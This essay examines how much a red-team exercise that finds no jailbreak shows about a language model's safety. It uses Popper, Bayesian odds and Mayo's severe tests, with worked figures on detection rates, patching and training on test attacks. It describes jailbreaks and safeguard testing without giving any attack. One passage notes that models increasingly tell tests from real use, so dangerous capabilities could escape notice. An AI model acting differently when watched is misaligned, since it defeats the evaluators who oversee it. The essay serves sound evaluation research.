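# What a failure to find flaws through adversarial testing establishes about safety

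## Adversarial testing and the report that nothing was found

Red teaming is the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses. In AI the system is usually a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People or other programs try to get the model to do something its developer has ruled out, such as helping someone break into a computer network. The developer learns what to fix from the attacks that succeed, and if none do, often publishes that result as a reason to think the model is safe. The strength of that reason depends on who looked for flaws, which flaws they looked for, and how likely they were to find a flaw if it was there.

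### Who does the attacking

The term "red teaming" comes from military war games, in which American "blue teams" played against an enemy "red team". Computer security adopted it for hackers who imitate an attacker against a particular network, and AI developers borrowed it from there. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, held a workshop on AI testing in December 2024 and found the practice much less settled in AI. Participants generally agreed that AI red teaming involves adversarial methods, but acknowledged that the field had no best practices for it. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that red teaming began as an exercise in critical thinking and has narrowed in generative AI to a search for flaws in individual models, which leaves out the users and the software around them.

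In a typical session, testers learn what the model is not supposed to do, then repeatedly prompt it to do it, changing strategy as they go. They are trying to get past its safeguards, which are any measures meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. Developers train the model itself to refuse, and may add classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor the conversation and block whatever looks dangerous. A jailbreak is an input or method that gets past a model's safeguards. Many jailbreaks are narrow and unlock one specific behaviour, as the AI company Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Developers worry most about the universal jailbreak, a single reusable method that gets past the safeguards for most harmful requests in a domain.

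Many kinds of people do adversarial testing, and some of it is automated. Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a technical document called a *System Card* (2026). The document lists tests of the cybersecurity safeguards by Anthropic's own staff, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, a government body), other outside testers, and participants in a bug bounty, which offers payment to outsiders who report flaws. Anthropic also hires crowd workers through data-work platforms for tasks that include adversarial testing. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how intensive automated red teaming found universal jailbreaks, which the company then used to strengthen the safeguards of its model GPT-5.6.

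### How red teaming differs from a benchmark

A benchmark gives every model the same fixed prompts. Scale AI's *Adversarial Robustness*, a public ranking that the company retired in January 2025, used 1,000 human-written prompts and ranked models by how many harmful answers they gave. The prompts were adversarial, using slang, invented stories and appeals to authority, but they stayed the same however a model responded. A red-teamer can read a refusal and try something else, and may spend a week on one idea. A benchmark therefore produces a failure rate for comparing models, while a red-team exercise produces specific failures, or none, for a given amount of effort.

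The usual rate is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that a stated scoring rule counts as successful. OpenAI instead reports how often its models refuse. On the company's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If anything short of a refusal counts as a success for the attacker, the attack success rate fell from 41% to 8.5%. The two kinds of test overlap, because OpenAI also reruns jailbreaks that red-teamers found in earlier rounds as fixed questions for the new model.

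Whether a test reports a flaw depends partly on its scoring rule. In the human red teaming behind *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on classifiers of the kind described above, participants had to find one strategy that drew detailed answers to all eight target questions. An answer counted if it earned at least half the score that a model without safeguards would get. The research nonprofit FAR.AI calls a method universal when it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. A method that worked on seven out of eight questions would meet FAR.AI's standard but not the one in *Constitutional Classifiers++*.

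A null result occurs when a test or search finds no failure of the kind sought, even if it finds others. For example, testers who find a dozen narrow jailbreaks but no universal one have a null result for universal jailbreaks.

### The claim in its usual form

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), reported that an external bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing. It added that outside red-teaming organisations had so far found none on long agentic tasks, in which the model works through many steps by itself. Three days later, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* put total testing at thousands of hours, shared among the US government, UK AISI, several private organisations and the company's own teams, and still reported no universal jailbreak.

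Anthropic qualified these numbers. The announcement says that UK AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak within a brief initial testing window, and the later statement says that somebody will probably find one eventually. The system card describes breaking the cyber safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". The company's stated aim is to make jailbreaks so slow and costly that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale, which is a much weaker claim than that none exist. Such qualifications are often lost when others report the results. SecurityWeek, a trade news site, reported that independent red teaming "failed to uncover critical bypasses", which is a much broader claim than that it found no universal jailbreaks on long agentic tasks.

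Outside testers also publish null results. In July 2026, FAR.AI ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each of four leading models, using more than 60 publicly documented techniques. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports 448 universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5, 249 in Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. These null results are more informative than a count of hours spent testing, because the same search found universal jailbreaks in other models. However, the search covered only known techniques, and FAR.AI warns that a model that meets its minimum standard is not necessarily secure.

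Suppose a report states only the number of testers, the hours they spent, and that they found no universal jailbreak. A reader would not know exactly which flaw the testers were looking for, or what they would have dismissed as too minor to count. Within days of the Fable 5 launch, Anthropic and the US government were in dispute over how serious a flaw must be to count.

The reader also doesn't know how likely the testers were to succeed. A thousand hours could be one expert working for half a year or a thousand curious people spending an hour each. In the *Constitutional Classifiers++* tests, participants reported their own development time, and the researchers' query total excluded users with few refusals, who might not have been red-teaming at all. The result can also depend on whether the model can distinguish a test from real use. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio,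 Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that models now do this more often, so dangerous capabilities could escape notice before release.

The value of a report that nothing was found also depends on who looked and how their findings were reported. As CSET points out, a company that organises a red-team exercise is predicting what harm its model might do, and that prediction shapes the choice of testers, the scenarios they get and the decisions that follow. Companies also keep the details of their testing private, partly to protect proprietary data and partly because the details could help an attacker. These are decent reasons, but outsiders see only a summary by the party with the most to gain. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) is harsher, and finds that much red teaming fits the phrase "security theater", because the developer acknowledges a worry and then points to the exercise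 as a sign that the worry is under control.

CSET's most useful observation is that people often treat red teaming as a guarantee of safety, when it only gives an indicator of how a model might fail. A developer that promises to "red-team this AI model for safety" is promising to try to measure how safe the model is. Many listeners take this as a promise that the model will be safe afterwards, but measuring a model's safety does not make it safer.

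Researchers can make the same mistake. *ARES* (2026) presents a system that automatically attacks a model and then repairs it. After the repair, a second round of red teaming found vulnerabilities at a rate of 4.3%, down from 63.5%, and the paper takes this as "proving its effectiveness in eliminating the vast majority of discoverable vulnerabilities". The drop is large and worth having. It shows that the second round found far less than the first, but not whether a different attacker would also find far less.

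### Two slogans about finding nothing

Around 1970, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote that testing a program can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. This is partly because most programs have too many possible inputs to test. A program that multiplies two 32-bit numbers has 2^64 possible inputs, and a machine that checked a billion of them every second would need about 585 years to finish. Testers therefore check a tiny fraction, and the rest may contain inputs that trigger a bug. A language model accepts whole documents and long conversations, so testers can check a far smaller fraction of its possible inputs. CSET draws the same conclusion about red teaming, which can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none does.

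Contrary to the familiar proverb, absence of evidence can be evidence of absence when the evidence would probably have turned up if the thing were there. For example, a clean X-ray gives a doctor some reason to think the bone is whole.

The reply is compatible with Dijkstra's point, which was about proof. He was right that no run of clean tests proves a program correct unless it covers every input. The reply is about degree of support, and a result can support a claim strongly without proving it. Philosophers of science, notably Karl Popper and Deborah Mayo, have worked out in detail what a claim gains by surviving a serious attempt to refute it. A little mathematics helps to show how much support a clean result gives.

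### Odds, and a lost key

Suppose Anna has lost her key and thinks it is equally likely to be in the house or in the street. Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so the odds that the key is in the house are 1 to 1.

She searches the house. When a key is in there, a search like hers finds it 80% of the time. That figure is her detection rate. This time she finds nothing. If the key is in the house, the chance of that outcome was 20%. If the key is in the street, it was 100%, since she cannot find a key that is not there. Dividing the first number by the second gives the likelihood ratio, here 0.2, and the rule for changing her mind is a single multiplication:

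odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

Her new odds are 0.2, or 1 to 5, which is a probability of about 17% that the key is in the house. Everything turned on how good the search was:

| Anna's search | Detection rate | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the key is still in the house |
|---|---|---|---|
| A glance at the hall table | 10% | 0.9 | 47% |
| An ordinary search | 80% | 0.2 | 17% |
| Every drawer and pocket | 99% | 0.01 | 1% |

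In all three cases Anna can truthfully say that she looked and found nothing. The last column supports both Dijkstra's point and the reply to it. The number reaches zero only if the detection rate is exactly 100%, but it does fall, and it falls a long way with a good search.

Anna's starting odds matter as well. If she clearly remembers putting the key down in the kitchen, and so starts with odds of 9 to 1 that it is in the house, the ordinary search lowers them to 1.8 to 1, which is still about a 64% chance.

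The same sum works for a model, with "the model is unsafe" in place of "the key is in the house". The likelihood ratio of a null result is the probability of finding nothing if the model is unsafe, divided by the probability of finding nothing if it is safe. One complication is that testers can also raise a false alarm, and report a serious flaw in a model that is acceptable. The general formula for a null result allows for this:

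likelihood ratio = (1 − detection rate) / (1 − false-alarm rate)

If testing has a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, a null result is a quarter as likely when the system has a flaw as when it doesn't, a ratio of 0.25. When the two rates are equal, the ratio is 1 and, however hard the testers worked, a null result is no evidence about whether the system has a flaw.

A tester's ability to break things is therefore not quite the right measure of a test. According to Anthropic's June statement, every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to non-universal jailbreaks. If so, a team that counted any jailbreak as a failure would eventually report one in every model, safe or not, and its reports would not help anyone tell safe models from unsafe ones. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) extends this point to automated and adaptive red teaming as well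 as benchmarks. It argues that a procedure is only as useful as its power to distinguish between the two hypotheses, and that attack success by itself does not measure that power.

Kaur finds that, for harms an unsafe model would produce often enough, a model's passing a modest-sized benchmark without a failure can be stronger evidence than a single reproduced failure. This is consistent with Dijkstra if "safe" means that the model fails rarely enough, rather than never. One failure proves that a flaw exists but not that failures are frequent, and a long record without failures can be good evidence that they are not. For rare and catastrophic harms, however, Kaur finds that no fixed benchmark of feasible size gives the evidence of safety one would want.

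### From "nobody broke it" to "we can release it"

A developer who justifies a release by saying that adversarial testing found no flaws relies on an argument with six steps, and a weak step undermines all the steps that depend on it.

1. Search. Somebody tried to make the system fail, with a certain amount of skill, time and access.
2. Detection. If the system had a flaw of the kind sought, this search would probably have found it.
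3. Bound. Since the search found nothing, such flaws are rarer than some stated rate, or cost more than some stated effort to find.
4. Property. The flaw that the testers sought is the one that matters when people ask whether the system is safe.
5. Report. The published account matches what the testers found, including the attempts that came close.
6. Decision. The risk that remains is small enough for the use the developer has in mind.

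## How surviving an attempted refutation supports a claim

Anyone who concludes from a clean red-team exercise that a system is safe to release assumes that the testers had a good chance of finding a flaw. Philosophers of science have debated since the 1930s why this matters and how much surviving a hard test supports a claim. The best-known answers come from Karl Popper, the Bayesians and Deborah Mayo, who all agree that passing an easy test provides almost no support. They disagree about whether passing a hard test gives any reason to expect success next time, which is what a developer most wants to know.

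### Popper on corroboration

In *Science; Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1962) describes friends who admired Marx, Freud and the psychologist Alfred Adler, and who saw confirmations of their theories everywhere because the theories could explain whatever happened. Popper came to see this as a defect, because if a theory fits every possible event, an event that fits it is no evidence for it. A developer who counts ten thousand harmless conversations about cooking as evidence of safety makes the same mistake, since a dangerous model would have been just as harmless in those conversations.

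Popper proposed to count as evidence only the results of serious attempts to prove a theory wrong. A single white crow refutes the claim that all crows are black, which even a million black crows would not prove. He called a theory that had stood up to severe tests "corroborated". He gave up the word "confirmed" because other philosophers had begun to use it as a synonym for "probable".

Popper thought that a theory's support depends on how hard its tests were, not just on how many it passed. The mere absence of a refutation was not enough for him, since anyone can invent any number of theories that fit the observations so far. Far more people have seen black crows than have measured the charge of the electron, yet he judged Robert Millikan's value for the charge to be better corroborated than the claim that crows are black, because its tests were harder. He also thought that repeating a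 similar test soon adds very little, unless it takes the theory into a new field. By this standard, a thousand hours of red teaming could support a safety claim less than ten hours would, if the testers spent the thousand on rewordings of one idea.

Popper gave a formula for how hard a test is, which Rubin (2025), in *Preregistration Does Not Improve the Transparent Evaluation of Severity*, sets out. Let h be the claim under test, e the result, and b the background knowledge that everyone accepts for the moment. Then

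severity = P(e | h and b) / P(e | b)

where the bar means "given". The ratio is high when the claim makes the result likely and nobody would otherwise have expected it. Popper also required the attempt at refutation to be sincere. He didn't mean the tester's state of mind, and he offered two signs to look for. The result should be improbable on background knowledge alone, with a probability well below one half, and the claim should predict something that a serious rival theory denies.

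His degree of corroboration uses the same ingredients:

C = (P(e | h) − P(e)) / (P(e | h) − P(e and h) + P(e))

Every probability here is conditional on the background knowledge. C is zero when the result has no bearing on the claim and negative when the result counts against it. Philosophers still dispute whether any such measure can adequately measure corroboration. *Two Impossibility Results for Measures of Corroboration* (Sprenger, 2015) is one of the papers that criticize these measures.

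Popper denied that even the best test record makes a theory probable. Suppose a developer claims that no attack on its model succeeds within 1,000 hours of work. This implies the weaker claim that no attack succeeds within ten hours, so on any evidence the stronger claim is at most as probable as the weaker one. Popper thought that anyone who wants high probability above all should therefore say as little as possible. But testers have many more chances to refute the stronger claim, and if it survives them, Popper ranks it as better corroborated.

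This rests on Popper's rejection of induction, the inference from observed cases to unobserved ones. According to Norton's *The Rise and Fall of Karl Popper's Anti-inductivism*, Popper held that nobody can justify inductive inference and that science must therefore do without it. Corroboration is a report on how a theory has performed up to a given date and, in Popper's words, "could not be used to predict future performance".

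### Salmon's objection

The American philosopher Wesley Salmon argued for years, most fully in *Rational Prediction* (1981), that if corroboration is only a report on a theory's past tests, it gives no rational ground for acting on one unrefuted theory rather than another. He accepts that we should drop refuted theories, but many theories remain unrefuted at any time, and they predict different things. For example, "this model resists all attacks" and "this model resists all attacks until November, and none after that" have passed exactly the same tests so far. If he is right, nothing follows from those results about which theory will do better in future, which is a problem for someone who has to decide whether to release the model.

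John Watkins, who defended Popper, replied that a person who has to choose should take the better corroborated theory, "since he has nothing else to go on". Salmon pointed out that the person could also toss a coin, or pick the theory whose statement has fewer letters. Watkins meant that there is no other *rational* basis, but that assumes corroboration is a rational basis, which is what he had to show.

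Popper replies by distinguishing relying on a theory from preferring it. He says nobody should rely on any theory, since none can be proved true, but we have to act, and it is rational to prefer the best-tested theory because nothing is more rational than a well-conducted critical discussion. Salmon parodies this argument by saying that believing fortune-cookie predictions isn't irrational either, if nothing else is more rational. Salmon accepts that a statement about past tests contains no prediction, but argues that the rule "act on the best-tested theory" needs a defence because it greatly affects what people predict.

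Frederick (2020), who shares Popper's outlook, argues in *Falsificationism and the Pragmatic Problem of Induction* that Popper's advice about action contradicts his own solution to the problem of induction. Frederick thinks a purely negative, falsificationist answer to the pragmatic problem is still available.

Salmon's position seems stronger than Popper's for release decisions. One of his examples is the first man-made atomic pile, in Chicago, whose builders had to predict whether they could control the chain reaction. Their theory's excellent record would not have helped them if it implied nothing about that afternoon's experiment. They needed some assumption that connects past tests to future behaviour. Salmon suspects that Popper himself made such an assumption in believing that the world contains stable regularities. Hardly anyone objects to that assumption in physics, but with an AI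 model it needs checking case by case.

### The Bayesian account

Bayesians make the connection explicit by giving the claim a probability before the test and revising it afterwards, as Anna did with her lost key. Let p be the probability, before testing, that the system has no flaw of the kind sought, and let d be the detection rate. For simplicity, assume the testers never raise a false alarm.

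A null result can then come about in two ways. Either the system is sound, which has probability p, and the testers rightly find nothing, or it is flawed and they miss the flaw, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − d). The probability that the system is sound, given a null result, is the share of the total that the sound case makes up:

probability after = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − d))

If 500 of 1,000 systems are sound and testing has a detection rate of 0.9, the 500 sound systems pass along with 50 flawed ones, so 91% of the 550 that pass are sound. With a detection rate of 0.3, 350 flawed systems pass, and the sound share of those that pass is 59%. With a detection rate of zero, every flawed system passes, so a pass leaves the probability that a system is sound at 50%.

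Popper's two measures can be worked out for the same cases:

| Probability of soundness before | Detection rate | Popper's severity | Popper's C | Probability of soundness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.82 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.18 | 0.11 | 0.59 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 5.26 | 0.74 | 0.53 |

The probability of a claim after a test is its probability before the test multiplied by Popper's measure of the test's severity. Popper and the Bayesians therefore use the same ratio but disagree about what to do with it.

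The case with a starting probability of 0.1 shows how far Popper's score can diverge from the probability that a system is sound. Nearly everyone expected this system to break, and it had only a 19% chance of surviving. It is the only case in the table that satisfies Popper's demand for an improbable result, and it gets by far his highest score. But the chance that the system is sound is still only 53%, because the expectation that it would break was reasonable and one good test doesn't outweigh it. The claim that a system survived an impressive test is therefore different from the claim that it is probably sound, though someone writing a press release could easily confuse the two.

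Popper would have refused to assign the starting probabilities in the first column. He argued that in a large enough universe, any universal law has a probability of practically zero, whatever the evidence. This is less of a problem for a claim about one computer system than for a law of nature, but the starting probability still needs a basis, and people who start from different probabilities will still disagree after the test.

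In *The Certainty Bound* (2026), Pollanen calculates how strong evidence must be to raise a claim's probability to a given level. He is writing about statistically significant findings in science, but the same calculation applies to null results. To raise a claim's probability from 10% to 95%, a result must be 171 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. A red team that raises no false alarms would therefore have to miss no more than one in 171 flawed systems, a detection rate of about 99.4%. Pollanen adds that once a study has reduced its evidence to a yes or no, effort matters only if it changes the starting probability or the error rates. Extra hours of testing that don't improve the detection rate therefore don't strengthen the conclusion.

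A test that had no chance of detecting a flaw gives no evidence that the flaw is absent. The astrophysicist Arthur Eddington imagined a naturalist who fishes with a net of two-inch mesh and concludes from his catch that no sea creature is less than two inches long. The philosopher Elliott Sober used this example in his work on absence of evidence. On his account, finding nothing is evidence of absence only if that result was more likely when the thing is absent than when it is present. The net would have brought up the same catch whether or not the sea was full of small fish, so the catch is not evidence that there are none. If a finer net had also caught no small fish, that would have been good evidence. Red-teamers are similarly limited by the techniques they know. FAR.AI's search, for example, would have missed any flaw that only an unpublished technique can reach.

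Testers are often good at finding some flaws and bad at finding others, so a single detection rate d can mislead. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model is sound, a 25% chance that it has a shallow flaw, which the testers would find nine times in ten, and a 25% chance that it has a deep flaw, which they would find one time in ten. If they find nothing, the chance that the model is sound rises to 67%, the chance of a shallow flaw falls to about 3%, and the chance of a deep flaw rises to 30%. Finding nothing is strong evidence against a shallow flaw but only weak evidence against a deep one, which the testers would usually miss. As a shallow flaw becomes less likely, both other possibilities become more likely. A developer could therefore truthfully announce that testing had made it more confident in the model, even though the flaw that an expert attacker would look for had become more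 likely.

### Mayo on severe tests

Deborah Mayo wants to keep Popper's emphasis on hard tests without adopting his scepticism about the future or the Bayesians' prior probabilities. She applies probability to the test procedure rather than to the claim. For her, a claim passes a severe test when it passes a test it would very probably have failed, or done less well on, if it were false. When the claim is that a system has no flaw of a given kind, the severity of a test that finds none is the test's detection rate for that kind of flaw.

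Mayo distinguishes weak and strong principles of severity. Under the weak principle, passing a test is no evidence for a claim if the test had little chance of exposing the claim's faults. Much of what developers publish about red teaming fails this principle because it gives no information about what the testers could have found. The strong principle adds that a claim does gain evidence when it passes a test that was very capable of exposing its faults. Mayo (2006), in *Critical Rationalism and Its Failure to Withstand Critical Scrutiny*, complains that Popper's followers never showed why anyone should accept such a principle. She defends it by arguing that a procedure that reliably catches errors is worth trusting when it catches none. Her argument partly meets Salmon's demand because it gives a reason for acting on the result of a severe test, but it requires accepting a form of induction.

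Mayo also objects that Popper treats severity as a relation between statements and ignores how the result came about. Rubin gives the example of a researcher who runs three statistical tests, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, and publishes only the one that gave a positive result. The chance of at least one false positive is 14%, so by Mayo's measure the severity of the published result falls from 0.95 to 0.86. Popper's formula gives the same severity whether or not the researcher ran the other two tests.

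Something similar can happen with red teams. Suppose a developer hires three independent teams, each with an 80% chance of finding a certain flaw, and publishes only a clean report. If the flaw exists, there is a 49% chance that at least one team misses it and gives the developer a clean report to publish. The published report therefore has a severity of 0.51, although each team's own test had a severity of 0.8.

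Rubin defends Popper by arguing that science doesn't need unbiased researchers, because colleagues with other biases will attack any published claim, and researchers can tell good tests from bad by arguing in public. This defence applies poorly to red teaming, because companies keep the details of their tests private. Outside critics can't judge whether a test was a genuine attempt at refutation without knowing what it involved.

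Mayo argues against the Bayesians that nobody knows the starting probabilities. Machete (2026) sides with her in *Statistical Significance Revisited*, calling the starting probability impossible to compute in practical situations. He also cites the statistician David Sprott, who remarked that Bayes's theorem requires all the hypotheses to be listed in advance, so an idea nobody has thought of gets a probability of zero. That is a serious worry in a field where new kinds of jailbreak keep appearing. A Bayesian can assign some probability to a kind of flaw nobody has imagined, but must then guess how likely the testers were to find it.

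Bayesians can reasonably reply that equally severe tests can leave systems with very different probabilities of being sound. In the table above, two cases have a detection rate of 0.9, so for Mayo the null result is equally severe in both. Yet the system is probably sound in one case and only slightly more likely than not to be sound in the other. A developer who knows that every earlier system of the same type broke within weeks would be foolish to ignore that record. Cella and Martin (2023) argue in *Possibility-theoretic statistical inference offers performance and probativeness assurances* that the standard statistical methods Mayo builds on can detect conflict between data and a hypothesis but cannot express positive support for it. A test that fails to reject "this model is safe" has found no conflict with that hypothesis, but it has not shown that the data support it.

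The dispute between Bayesians and followers of Mayo matters less for reporting than it seems, because both need the detection rate to interpret a null result. Testers can estimate this rate, which is the probability that they would have found a given kind of flaw if it were present, and publish it. Readers can then combine it with their own view of how likely the flaw was before testing.

*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) describes a test for AI that is built on Mayo's principle. It checks whether an algorithm meant to predict one outcome, such as who will do well at university, is really predicting something it shouldn't, such as an applicant's gender or race. The test compares how well the algorithm predicts the intended and forbidden outcomes, and is designed so that an algorithm that does no better on the intended outcome will very probably fail.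 In the paper's admissions example, the algorithm passed for gender but not for race.

When there is too little data, an algorithm usually fails to pass Coston's test, and she treats that outcome as inconclusive. Red teaming normally reverses this burden of proof, so when testers with too little time or skill find nothing, the outcome looks like success. A developer could follow Coston's approach by not counting a null result as a pass until somebody has shown that the same testers catch flaws of that kind at a high enough rate.

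### A claim that one attack can refute

Red teaming seems, at first, to fit Popper's account of testing well. "No attack within this budget succeeds" is a universal claim, like the one about crows, and one successful attack refutes it. Such a claim is more testable the more outcomes it rules out. "No one can make this model give detailed answers to these eight questions in under 1,000 hours" is therefore much more testable than "Our model is robust," which rules out almost nothing. Popper would have classed the second claim with palmists' prophecies, which are so vague that they are almost bound to come true.

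Popper insisted that a refutation be repeatable, so that others can check it. This requirement matters for language models because they pick their words partly at random, so an attack may work only once in five hundred tries. Anyone who claims a model is safe has to say before testing whether such a rare success would refute the claim.

In other respects red teaming is unlike physics. Developers change their systems in response to attacks and may train them on the attacks they later use as tests, and the systems face opponents who want them to fail. Each of these differences can weaken the argument from a null result, though sometimes only for claims that were already too broad.

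### Patching after each break

When an observation contradicts a theory, its defenders can always rescue it by adding an exception, such as "all swans are white, except in Australia." Popper wanted to forbid such ad hoc repairs because each one narrows the theory and makes it harder to test. A developer who responds to each jailbreak with a patch seems to be making the same kind of repair.

Someone who defends the theory that all swans are white by making an exception for Australia changes only the theory, whereas a patch changes the system itself and may remove the flaw. A patch that blocks only one particular wording of an attack is still like the exception for Australia. If a patch removes the weakness behind the attack, variants of the attack should fail too, and testers can check this by trying them.

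After a system is patched, how far earlier test results still apply depends on the patch. If the patch only adds a filter that can block answers but never change them, any attack that failed against the old version will also fail against the new one, so those null results still hold. Retraining can change a model's behaviour on any input, including inputs nobody meant to affect. Attacks that failed before retraining may therefore work afterwards, and testers can only find out by repeating them.

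If testers find no flaws in version 3 of a system, later changes do not weaken that evidence, but they limit the claim it supports to version 3. Anyone who wants to extend the claim to version 7 needs an argument that the later changes did not affect the relevant behaviour. If a developer adds up the hours spent testing all seven versions and reports the total as one long test of the final version, the total overstates the support for that version.

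Patching can also weaken support for the final version if the developer stops at the first clean round. Suppose the patches are useless, so the flaw is always there, and each round of testing has an 80% chance of finding it. A developer who keeps patching and retesting until a round comes up clean will eventually get a clean round, and has a 67% chance of getting one within five rounds. By Mayo's standard, the procedure as a whole is a poor test, even though each round was a fairly good one.

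A Bayesian would give the clean fifth round the same weight whether the developer had planned five rounds or would have gone on to fifty. Machete notes that methods using only the likelihood of the data give the same result whatever the stopping rule, and he counts this against them. But a Bayesian would also count the four earlier breaks as data, and they suggest that this developer's patches don't usually work. If those breaks lower the probability that the latest patch worked to 20%, a clean round with an 80% detection rate raises it to only 56%. Starting from 50%, the same round would have raised it to 83%. Both schools advise publishing the failed rounds along with the clean one, though for different reasons.

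Testers who broke four versions of a system have shown that they can find flaws in systems like it, which most red-team reports don't establish. Their failure to break the fifth version is therefore some evidence that it is safe, unless the developer only learned which attacks these testers tend to use and blocked those.

### Testing on the attacks used in training

Developers collect jailbreaks and train their models to refuse them. Developers such as OpenAI also keep collections of jailbreaks to use as tests. If the same jailbreak is used for both training and testing, a new model's refusal may show little more than that the training worked on that jailbreak.

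Philosophers call this the problem of accommodation and prediction. A theory accommodates a fact if its author built it to fit that fact, and predicts the fact if it fits without having been built to. Popper gave great weight to prediction. The economist John Maynard Keynes, who also wrote on probability, thought prediction had no special value, because the logical relation between evidence and theory is the same whichever came first.

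John Worrall, a philosopher of science in Popper's tradition, took a middle position. He argued that whether a fact supports a theory depends on whether the author used it to build the theory, not on when the fact was discovered. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit drifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. Einstein's general relativity gave the right figure, and this result counted in the theory's favour because Einstein had not adjusted the theory to produce it. Philosophers call such evidence "use-novel".

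A set of red-teaming attacks can become almost useless as a test of general safety once a developer trains the model on it. Suppose that 100 known jailbreaks would expose a flawed model 90% of the time. The developer then trains the model on those same 100 until it refuses nearly all of them, whatever other weaknesses remain. A model that is still flawed now passes perhaps 98% of the time, so the detection rate has dropped to 2%, and a pass raises the probability that the model is sound from 50% to only 50.5%.

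Evidence does not have to be novel to support a claim. Mayo (1996), in *Severe Tests and Novel Evidence*, grants that novelty and severity often go together but denies that they always do. Someone who weighs a parcel and reports that it weighs three kilos has based the claim entirely on the data, but the claim is still well supported because a decent scale would have shown a different number if the weight had been different. Similarly, running the 100 jailbreaks is an excellent test of whether the model resists those 100 jailbreaks, even if the developer trained it on every one of them. This result can be useful because real attackers do copy published attacks.

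When a model is tested with attacks it was trained on, passing is mainly evidence that it resists those attacks and close variants of them. It is much weaker evidence that the model resists attacks in general than passing a test with new attacks would be.

New prompts are no use if any model would refuse them. Holding back a random tenth of a collection of attacks for testing doesn't help much either if the model trains on the other nine tenths and they contain the same tricks in slightly different words. A better test is to hold back a whole family of attacks, train the model on the rest, and then test it on that family.

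### No opponent in nature

Salmon thought that Popper had assumed, without saying so, that the world is uniform and that what held yesterday will hold tomorrow. This assumption works well for the laws of physics, since gravity doesn't weaken when somebody publishes a paper about it. But once a model is on the market, people look for exceptions to the claim that it is safe, and they change their methods when one fails.

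How much harm this does depends on the claim. One claim might be that no input of a certain length makes this version of the model reveal a certain recipe. Like a claim in physics, it is true or false regardless of who tests it. Clever attackers may sooner find any counterexample that exists, but their arrival doesn't change the evidence for the claim.

Whether anyone will get the recipe out of the model depends heavily on who tries. Suppose a good red team has found nothing and the chance of a remaining flaw is 9%. If the only danger were ordinary users stumbling on the flaw, and they had a 5% chance of doing so within a year if one exists, the chance of a break that year would be under 0.5%. If determined attackers had a 95% chance of finding it, the chance of a break would be nearly 9%. The test record is the same in both cases, so a developer needs a separate estimate of who will attack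 and how hard they will try to get from "probably no flaw" to "no break this year".

Testers tend to find the easy flaws, so if they have done their job, the remaining ones are likely to be hard to find. An accident or a careless user is unlikely to trigger those flaws, but a patient attacker may still find them. The attacker has more time than the testers had, can read about what they tried, and can continue from where they stopped.

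## How likely the testers were to find a flaw

Bayesians and followers of Mayo both need to know how often the testers would have found a flaw if there was one. Few red-team reports give this figure. Developers could measure it by giving the testers a system with a known flaw and recording how often they find it. Engineers have done this with ordinary software since the 1970s, and AI researchers have begun to do it with language models. In one large experiment, an automated tester that used ordinary chat found the planted flaw in about a third of its attempts.

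### Evidence in bits

Kaur converts the likelihood ratio of a null result into bits, a unit in which independent pieces of evidence add up instead of multiplying. One bit in favour of safety halves the odds that the model is unsafe, and two bits quarter them. With q1 for the detection rate and q0 for the false-alarm rate, her measure is

bits per trial = |log2((1 − q1) / (1 − q0))|

Suppose a red-team campaign finds harm in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. The chance that it finds nothing is then 10% if the model is unsafe and 90% if it is acceptable. The ratio of these probabilities is 1/9, which is 3.17 bits of evidence that the model is acceptable. Someone who started at even odds would now put the chance that the model is unsafe at 10%.

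A second team also finds harm in 90% of unsafe models, but it reports harm in 85% of acceptable ones too. A clean campaign by this team therefore provides just under 0.6 bits of evidence. Five independent clean campaigns provide 2.92 bits, still less than one clean campaign by the first team. The two teams would seem equally good if judged only by how often they find harm in unsafe models. Kaur chose these rates for illustration, and they don't describe any published procedure.

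She writes that the evidence depends on the gap between the two rates, but the gap in percentage points can mislead. A team with a detection rate of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 50% has the same 49-point gap as a team with rates of 50% and 1%. Yet a null result from the first team provides 5.6 bits of evidence and one from the second only 1 bit, because the first team misses 1% of flaws and the second misses half. The first team would also wrongly reject half of all acceptable models, so a developer has an obvious reason to prefer the second.

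The false-alarm rate is harder to measure than the detection rate because measuring it requires a model that everyone agrees is acceptable. Kaur advises using an upper limit when nobody can estimate the rate itself. If a team detects 90% of flaws and its false-alarm rate is at most 20%, a null result provides at least 3 bits of evidence.

### One campaign is one trial

These calculations depend on the number of trials, which may be far smaller than the number of prompts the testers report. Kaur argues that an expert who sends a hundred prompts, choosing each one based on the last reply, has run one trial. All the prompts come from the same person, with the same knowledge and mistaken ideas, so if one fails to find a flaw, the next is likely to fail for the same reason.

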